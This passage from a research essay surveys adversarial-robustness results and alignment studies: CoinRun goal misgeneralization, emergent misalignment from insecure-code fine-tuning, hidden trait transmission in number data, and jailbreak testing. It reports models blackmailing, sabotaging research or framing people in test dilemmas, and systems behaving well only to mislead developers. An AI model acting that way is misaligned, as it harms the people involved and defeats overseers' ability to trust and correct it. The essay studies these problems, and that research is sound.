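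They got a similar effect without the squeeze by increasing weight decay, one of the regularizers that Zhang and colleagues had tested. As the network went from using 29 dimensions to 6, the correlation rose from 0.14 to 0.79. A standard technique for improving generalization may therefore make networks easier to fool. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026), a survey, is more cautious about the whole account and warns that a formula for the attack does not by itself show that superposition is the cause.

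If superposition is a main cause of adversarial vulnerability, Gorton and Lewis expect that making a network more robust will unavoidably limit what it can do, because it will store fewer features. They also expect robustness and interpretability research to have closely aligned goals, since overlapping features make a network both easier to fool and harder to understand.

### How robust the best networks are

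Progress on robustness itself has been slower. RobustBench, a public leaderboard, ranks networks by their accuracy on CIFAR-10 when an attacker may change each color value by up to 8 of its 255 steps. In April 2026 it included these results:

| Network | Ordinary accuracy | Accuracy under attack |
|---|---|---|
| No defense | 94.78% | 0% |
| Mądry and colleagues' adversarial training | 87.14% | 44.04% |
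| Highest-ranked network, from 2024 | 93.68% | 73.71% |
| A network with proofs of robustness, from 2020 | 44.73% | 32.64% (32.24% proved) |

After more than a decade of work and thousands of papers on adversarial examples, the best network still fails on about a quarter of slightly altered images. Much of the improvement came by October 2020, when the best entry had reached 65.87%, and the next four years added about eight points. The 2024 network was still first in June 2026, according to *Sensitivity as a Double-Edged Sword* (2026). That network trained on 300 million synthetic images, 6,000 for every real image in the training set, which fits Schmidt and colleagues' theorem that robust accuracy can require far more data than ordinary accuracy. On CIFAR-100, which has 100 classes, the best entry on RobustBench has an accuracy of 42.66% under attack and 75.22% without one.

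Newer results are hard to place on this scale. *Neither Adversarial Training Nor Purification* (2026) reports 76.63% on CIFAR-10 for a defense that uses randomness, but under a different testing procedure. Stronger tests can also lower the leaderboard's own scores; one entry dropped from 71.28% to 64.20%.

The loss of ordinary accuracy, which Tsipras and colleagues proved unavoidable in one constructed case, looks small in the table but larger when robust networks are compared with the best undefended ones. *VanillaBench* (2026) lists the best undefended network at 99.44% on CIFAR-10, so the top robust network makes about 11 times as many errors on unaltered images. On ImageNet, robust networks had ordinary accuracies between 50% and 84%, compared with 93.58% for the best undefended network. A company that expects few attacks therefore has an obvious reason not to use robust networks.

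Provable robustness remains much lower than robustness measured by tests. In the table, the network with proofs is almost exactly as robust as its certificates guarantee, but it misclassifies more than half of ordinary images. Other certified networks do better against smaller changes. *LipNeXt* (2026) compares methods that limit how much a network's output can change when its input does. One earlier network in the comparison classified 73.3% of CIFAR-10 images correctly and had certificates for 47.1% at a straight-line distance of 108/255. A change of that size, spread evenly, is about two steps per color value. LipNeXt does better on nearly every measure, though an older method still has the highest certified accuracy at that distance, 49%.

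These certificates now take far less computation. Brau, Piras and colleagues (2026), in *Lipschitz Thinking*, describe ten years of work on networks that produce a certificate in the time it takes to classify an image once, whereas Cohen and colleagues' method had to classify thousands of noisy copies of the image. The guarantees still apply to small changes measured by a fixed distance.

### Language models and the loss of a clear target

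Most AI systems that people now use are language models, and it is hard even to say what a guarantee for them would cover. Rando, Zhang and colleagues (2025), at Anthropic and ETH Zurich, argue in *Position* that adversarial problems have become harder to define, solve and evaluate. They consider even the old problem of small perturbations largely unsolved. The group includes Nicholas Carlini, who keeps the running list of robustness papers.

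An attack on an image classifier succeeds when a small change to the image causes a wrong label, while an attack on a language model usually succeeds when it produces a harmful answer, and nobody has a formal definition of harm. Language model attacks also have no natural limit on the input. A picture of a cat should still be labeled "cat" after a small change, so it makes sense to measure distance from the original picture. But a language model should never give instructions for a weapon, whatever the user writes, so there is no original input to measure from, and certificates such as Cohen and colleagues' depend on having one.

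The search for worst cases has also become less reliable. Automated searches used to find the strongest attacks on image classifiers, but human experts still do better against language models. Researchers often use another language model to classify answers as harmful or not, and that model makes mistakes. A defense that filters answers in much the same way can get a nearly perfect score without being safe. Companies also update their models without announcing every change, so two groups may not be testing the same system.

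Rando and colleagues consider several replies. One is that the field has finally left toy problems for real ones, so the lack of neat results is a sign of maturity. Another is that newer models are harder to attack. They accept that this may be true on average but say worst-case security has barely improved. For research meant to advance understanding, they recommend returning to small, formal problems like those that norm-bounded perturbations once provided.

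This recommendation partly defends the older work, though it comes from people who doubt that the field is making progress. They value the perturbation problem because researchers could measure their progress on it, even without solving it. A funder who wanted guarantees for the systems now in use has got much less for the money, since most of the certificates don't apply to those systems.

### The experiments nobody ran

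Ilyas and colleagues used adversarial examples to build their training set but measured accuracy on ordinary images. Without adversarial examples, they would have needed another way to separate cues that agree on nearly every natural photograph. In this case, research on robustness and research on ordinary learning complemented each other, and the same people did both. Four of the six authors, Mądry, Santurkar, Tsipras and Logan Engstrom, had already worked together on the theorem about robustness and accuracy.

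Other advances did not depend on studying adversaries. Zhang and colleagues only shuffled labels, and the idea of superposition came from interpretability research, where its connection to adversarial examples was at first a side issue. The papers discussed here are also among the most instructive in a large literature. They prove that robustness research could improve our understanding of ordinary learning, but not that a typical paper on a new defense did.

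To measure what the field gave up, we would need a similar group of researchers who had spent the same years and money on ordinary generalization. The two certificates of 2017 allowed something like that comparison for a single result, but no such comparison seems to exist for the field as a whole. We can't tell from the experiments people ran whether robustness research delayed a good theory of generalization by years or not at all.

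## Experiments on learned goals: what the emphasis meant for alignment

A delay in the theory of generalization would have harmed alignment research only if that theory could help explain which goals trained systems learn. Researchers first showed experimentally in 2021, using a video game, that a trained system can learn a goal its designers did not intend.

### An agent that ran past the coin

CoinRun is a simple game that generates new levels automatically. In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021) trained an agent to play it with reinforcement learning, which strengthens actions that lead to reward. The agent starts at the left of each level, must get past monsters and obstacles, and earns 10 points for reaching a coin and nothing for anything else. In training, the coin was always at the far right, next to a wall. In testing, the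 researchers put the coin in a random place that the agent could reach. The agent still avoided the obstacles and ran to the right end, but it generally ignored the coin.

The reward was correct, since the agent received it only for reaching the coin. But "reach the coin" and "keep going right" earned the same points on every training level. The agent learned to keep going right, probably because that was easier.

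In another experiment, the team rewarded an agent for reaching a yellow line in a maze, then offered it a yellow gem and a red line. It chose the gem a reported 89% of the time. Neither choice was obviously wrong, because training had given the agent no reason to prefer color to shape. The preference must therefore have come from the network or the training method.

The CoinRun agent lacked a single consistent goal, even a wrong one. Its critic, which estimated future reward, had apparently learned to value the end wall, while its actor, which chose moves, had learned to go right. The critic's estimates were highest near the wall, and the presence of the coin made no discernible difference to them. When the researchers made the wall permeable, the actor ran through it all 114 times it got there, although the critic gave the highest value to standing just in front of it.

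Langosco and colleagues also proposed a formal test for goal misgeneralization. When an agent earns little reward in new conditions, the test measures whether pursuit of some goal explains its path better than a fixed rule with no goal. In a small grid world, one agent headed for the place where its target used to be. Its path was about 8 million times as probable under the goal explanation as under the alternative. For an agent that got stuck, the test put the probability of goal-directed behavior below 7%. The calculation quickly becomes intractable in larger environments, so nobody can yet apply it to a modern language model.

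The failure was easy to fix once the researchers knew about it. Placing the coin randomly in just 2% of training levels greatly improved the result. *Goal Misgeneralization* (Shah et al., 2022) found that an agent trained with coins anywhere in the last fifth of the level would go for coins anywhere in the level. *CoinRun* (2023) reports another fix: the agent kept learning on levels with moved coins but without reward information.

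The 2% result shows that standard generalization bounds could have helped little. On that mixture of levels, an agent that ignores the coin fails at most 2 percentage points more often than one that seeks it. The tightest of Zhu, Alur and Kang's recent bounds for a language model is 6 percentage points below the measured accuracy. A bound that loose could not distinguish the two agents, even though the training data was enough to tell them apart.

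Langosco and colleagues write that no earlier academic work had focused on goal misgeneralization, although people had discussed it online since at least 2016. DARPA's AI Forge guide did not name it as a cause of failures until 2026. The researchers met through the AI Safety Camp, which helped fund the project along with Open Philanthropy. Since a small team could do this experiment with modest support, a shortage of money poorly explains why nobody had done it earlier.

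### Why a certificate gives no information about goals

A CoinRun agent that seeks the coin and one that always heads right make the same moves on the training levels. If they also made the same moves with random noise added to the screen, Cohen and colleagues' smoothing method would give both agents identical certificates on every training image, because it uses only how often an agent chooses each move under noise.

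Moving the coin would also take the image far outside the certified region. The game's images are 64 by 64 pixels, with three color values per pixel. If the coin covers 6 by 6 pixels, erasing it in one place and drawing it in another changes 216 values. If each value changes by half its range, the straight-line distance is 0.5 × √216, or about 7.3. That is more than 11 times the radius of 0.64 in the earlier smoothing example.

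A bigger radius would not help, because a certificate proves that the answer stays the same. If the coin moves from the agent's right to its left, the agent should change direction. A certificate that covered this change would prove that the agent ignores where the coin is.

An agent with the right goal has to respond to some changes and ignore others, and someone has to determine which are which. Researchers who studied small perturbations avoided this problem by limiting the size of the changes they considered, but that limit excluded the changes that distinguish one goal from another.

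Worst-case reasoning can still be useful here if the opponent gets different options. Let c be the coin's position. A trainer could minimize

E[ max over c of loss(level, c) ]

This has the same form as robust risk, with coin positions in place of pixel changes. An opponent choosing the coin position c would have exposed the right-moving agent almost immediately, but the trainer would first have to think of moving the coin. Nobody has a comparable list of situations in which a language model's possible goals would lead to different behavior.

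### Insecure code and broad misalignment

In 2025, Jan Betley and colleagues found that training a language model on a narrow task could change its behavior far beyond that task. They fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o, or trained it further, on examples of insecure code. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) describes how, after 6,000 of these examples, a model starts praising dictators and recommending crimes in answer to questions unrelated to code. This effect, which Betley and colleagues called emergent misalignment, largely disappeared when they presented the same flawed code as material for a security course.

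The code was nearly identical in the two cases, so the model seems to have learned something from the intent the examples implied. An ordinary test of whether it could write insecure code would not have revealed this.

The size and generality of the effect are less certain. Schreiber and Goldstein (2026), in *Overtrained, Not Misaligned*, point out that the original team chose its eight main questions because the answers were interesting. The misalignment rate was 20% on those questions but only 6% on 48 questions the team had preregistered. Schreiber and Goldstein reproduced the effect in GPT-4o, but only two of 12 openly available models showed it in both training runs. Those two models each had more than 200 billion parameters.

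One experiment measured the difference between a model trained on insecure code and the same model trained on secure code. Both versions completed neutral sentences, such as one about what they would do if someone betrayed their trust. The version of DeepSeek-V3.1 trained on secure code wrote that it would end the friendship, while the version trained on insecure code described confronting the person with a gun.

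Schreiber and Goldstein also found that models usually learned the coding task before they became misaligned. In one DeepSeek run, misalignment appeared after step 8 of 40, when the model had acquired 93% of the skill. Across the seven runs with misalignment, stopping training early prevented it while keeping an average of 93% of the skill. They therefore consider emergent misalignment an avoidable result of training too long.

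In *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) tried different learning schedules for one narrow task and found no strong runs that were better aligned at the same or a lower training loss. The two results are compatible if stopping early gives up a little training loss. Together they suggest that the last small improvement on the task can greatly change the model's character, and that a developer who watched only the task score would hardly notice.

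*Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* reports that part of the cause of broad misalignment is already in the network before fine-tuning. It identifies a small set of directions in the model's internal activity that four unrelated kinds of bad training data had in common. Removing those directions throughout fine-tuning reduced broad misalignment from 27.7% to zero. Adding them to a model that had not been trained on bad data produced misalignment of up to 45.4%. Spreading a fixed amount of bad data over more subjects increased broad misalignment.

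A description-length argument might explain that last result. If the original model already contains a villainous persona, using it everywhere takes one instruction, while using it only for code also takes a condition that identifies code. Restricting it to four subjects takes four conditions, so the broad change becomes relatively simpler as subjects are added. But this explanation came after the experiment, and its simplest version doesn't explain why Schreiber and Goldstein's models learned the narrow task first.

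### Traits in a list of numbers

Misalignment can also spread through data that look harmless. *Language models transmit behavioural traits through hidden signals in data* describes fine-tuning GPT-4.1 on insecure code and having it generate number sequences. The researchers removed sequences that contained any of 34 numbers with bad associations, such as 666. Training on the remaining sequences could still make another model misaligned. Ilyas and colleagues' mislabeled photographs were similar in that networks learned patterns from them that people couldn't see.

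Simple algebra explains part of this if the two models start from the same weights. Suppose bad training moves the first model's weights by a small amount Δ. Let J record how each output changes with each weight, so that the first model's outputs shift by about JΔ. If the second model takes one small training step to match those outputs, measured by squared error, its weights move by ηJᵀJΔ, where η sets the size of the step. The overlap between this movement and Δ is

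η‖JΔ‖²

This can't be negative, so the second model moves toward the first or, at worst, gets no closer, whatever the outputs are about. The calculation gives only the direction of one small step, not the distance after thousands of steps or which traits will spread.

### Training on advice

Anthropic has studied the reverse problem, how to make good behavior spread. Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026), in *Teaching Claude Why*, tested older versions of its Claude models in fictional dilemmas where an AI could blackmail someone, sabotage research or frame a person for a crime. Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved in 22% of cases. The researchers then trained it on several kinds of conversation:

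| Added training data | Tokens | Misbehavior in the test dilemmas |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 22% |
| Refusals to misbehave in similar dilemmas | 30 million | 15% |
| Similar dilemmas, with more explicit ethical reasoning | About 30 million | About 3% |
| More of the same | 85 million | About 1% |
| Advice to people facing dilemmas of their own | 3 million | About 1% |
| The same kind of advice, without a final rewrite of the answers | Not given | 19% |

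The advice resembled the test much less, since the person faced the dilemma and the AI only talked about it. Yet training on it matched the results of the best test-like data with about a twenty-eighth as many tokens, and gave the best overall result on a broader automated audit of misaligned behavior. Kutasov and colleagues report that training directly on test-like dilemmas lowered the test score without reducing misalignment on separate audits. They warn that such training can hide a problem without solving it.

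In the final rewrite, Claude revised each answer to fit its constitution, Anthropic's statement of how the model should behave and why. Without that step, training on the advice was barely better than no added training, as the last row of the table shows. This suggests that distance from the test was not what made the advice work. The content of the reasons seems to have mattered most, although Kutasov and colleagues say they cannot fully explain several of their findings. They tested only Anthropic's models, and another company might get different results.

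In Betley and colleagues' work on emergent misalignment, training a model on one bad habit caused widespread misbehavior. Puzzlingly, training on good behavior in one kind of dilemma mostly improved behavior in that kind of dilemma. *Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 2026) reports that alignment training "often generalizes poorly" and that efforts to shape Claude's character often change its behavior only in narrow contexts. It also describes the shift by Anthropic's interpretability team toward monitoring models and tracing the causes of unwanted behavior, partly because newer models can solve more problems without writing out their reasoning, which makes their behavior harder to check from outside.

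Other recent evidence is more encouraging. Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026), in *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-Characterized Alignment Failures*, had AI agents search for training methods that would reduce ten known problems, including deception and flattery. The best methods also worked on a benchmark the agents had not used, in longer behavioral audits and on models up to 4.7 times as large. They outperformed methods from 28 experienced researchers who had up to eight hours each. But these failures already had public benchmarks, so the agents could improve generalization in practice, without a theory of it, by trying many methods and keeping the ones that scored well.

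### What theory would have helped

The theory most relevant to these results would predict which lesson a model will learn when its training data fit several. Tighter bounds on error for new data from the same source would have helped much less, because the CoinRun agent had already mastered its training levels, and Schreiber and Goldstein's models had nearly mastered writing insecure code before their characters changed.

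Generalization theorists still can't explain why training finds compressible networks. An explanation might also help predict whether training will produce a broad persona or a narrow habit. Alignment researchers lost something useful if defense money drew theorists away from this problem, but they probably lost little if those theorists would otherwise have refined uniform convergence bounds.

No existing theory predicts the main results. The closest is an empirical finding by Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues that a model's internal activity on a question, recorded before narrow fine-tuning, could predict how aligned its answer would be afterward. This helps identify vulnerable questions but doesn't explain why the training makes a model misaligned.

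A good prediction would also need more detail than a single misalignment rate. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026) compares eight models after fine-tuning on 13 datasets and scores eight kinds of behavior separately. Models with nearly the same overall rate could misbehave in different ways. A theory that predicted only the rate might not show whether a model had become deceptive or merely offensive.

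Some researchers are still trying to build the missing theory. *piramid progress and plans* describes a small group's attempt to explain feature learning and generalization at a level between individual weights and overall performance. The group's plans do not show that theorists could have produced such an explanation ten years ago if funders had asked for one.

### The case for worst-case alignment

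Some alignment researchers think average behavior is the wrong target. Paul Christiano argued in 2018, while working at OpenAI, that good average performance is not enough because a powerful system could do irreversible damage through an extremely rare failure. He concluded that developers need to ensure the system never fails too badly on any input, and he discussed adversarial training, verification and interpretability as ways to pursue this. The first two are central methods of robustness research, and his reason for wanting them did not involve a military enemy.

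A system can fail catastrophically even if its error rate is one that a theorist of ordinary generalization would call excellent. Suppose it fails this way on one input in a million. A test of 10,000 random inputs has only about a 1% chance of catching the failure, and reaching a 95% chance takes about 3 million inputs. If people send the system a billion requests a day, it will fail about 1,000 times a day.

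Random testing is even less useful if the system misbehaves only when it could get away with it. Carlsmith (2025), in *Giving AIs safe motivations*, calls situations where an AI could successfully go rogue "dangerous inputs". Developers can't safely test a system on these inputs, because a bad result might be irreversible. Good behavior in ordinary use may therefore reveal little about the cases that matter most. Evan Hubinger of Anthropic, writing as evhub (2025) in *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem*, considered most current language models "pretty well aligned" but was still very worried about future ones.

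On this view, robustness research gave alignment researchers practice with a problem they were going to face anyway. It could teach them how to search for failures, why apparent defenses break and what a proof can cover. Some safety philanthropists evidently valued this work, since they helped fund the Stanford certificates. Worst-case thinking has also spread beyond proofs. Shallow Review's *Reverse engineering*, part of a survey of AI safety research, lists "Worst Case" as the target of efforts to work out how networks function internally, and estimates that the equivalent of 100 to 200 full-time researchers work on them.

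The 2024 "Guaranteed Safe AI" proposal, by David Dalrymple and colleagues, is the most ambitious version of this approach. A world model describes mathematically how an AI system's actions affect the world, and a safety specification states which effects are acceptable. A verifier must then produce a proof, or another checkable guarantee, that the system meets the specification according to the world model. One coauthor, Christian Szegedy, helped start research on adversarial examples. Several others work on formal verification, which defense agencies have long supported, so the proposal is less clearly independent of military money than Christiano's work is.

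Resistance to misuse is a more immediate reason to study adversaries. If a safeguard stops 99% of attempts to get help with a biological weapon, someone who can make 300 independent attempts has a 95% chance of getting through. Companies therefore have to care about the best attack as well as the average one, and studying only ordinary generalization would have been a mistake for this part of AI safety. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* (2026) describes paying outsiders to find jailbreaks, which are inputs that get a model to bypass its safeguards. The company also built an automated system meant to find jailbreaks at least as well as hundreds of those outsiders combined.

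### The missing specification

Each of these guarantees needs a statement of what the system must not do. Norm-bounded theory has an unusually simple one, that the answer must not change when the input changes slightly. "Do not deceive the operator" has no comparable formula. A proof about pixels, however strong, does not give a verifier a standard for checking an AI agent's plans.

Christiano's version does not require a complete description of human values, because it needs to identify only unacceptable behavior. A company might train a second model to recognize that behavior, but this model would also learn from examples, so it could misjudge an unfamiliar case or an attack could fool it.

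A theory of ordinary generalization would not supply the specification either, but it might make a complete one less necessary by showing when a system that behaves well in safe situations will also behave well in dangerous ones. Carlsmith's plan depends partly on this kind of science, and on a way to rule out systems that behave well only to mislead their developers. So one of the strongest arguments for worrying about rare inputs is also a reason for alignment researchers to want better theories of generalization.

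Even a correct specification may not produce the right goal, as happened with the CoinRun reward. In 2021, Christiano, Ajeya Cotra and Mark Xu examined this problem with the example of an AI that guards a diamond in a vault. People watch through a camera and train the AI to answer their questions. It could learn to report what it knows or what people would believe after watching the video. People would rate both kinds of answer correct until a thief fooled the camera. After that, only an AI that reports what it knows would tell them the diamond was gone.

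Christiano and colleagues assumed that training might produce the second habit, and looked for a method that would work anyway. They considered the worst case among the things the AI might have learned. This is closer to uniform convergence, which has to allow for any model that training could select, than to a limit on pixel changes. They found counterexamples to the methods they considered, and in 2026 Chen and colleagues still cited the problem as an example of alignment work that is hard to supervise.
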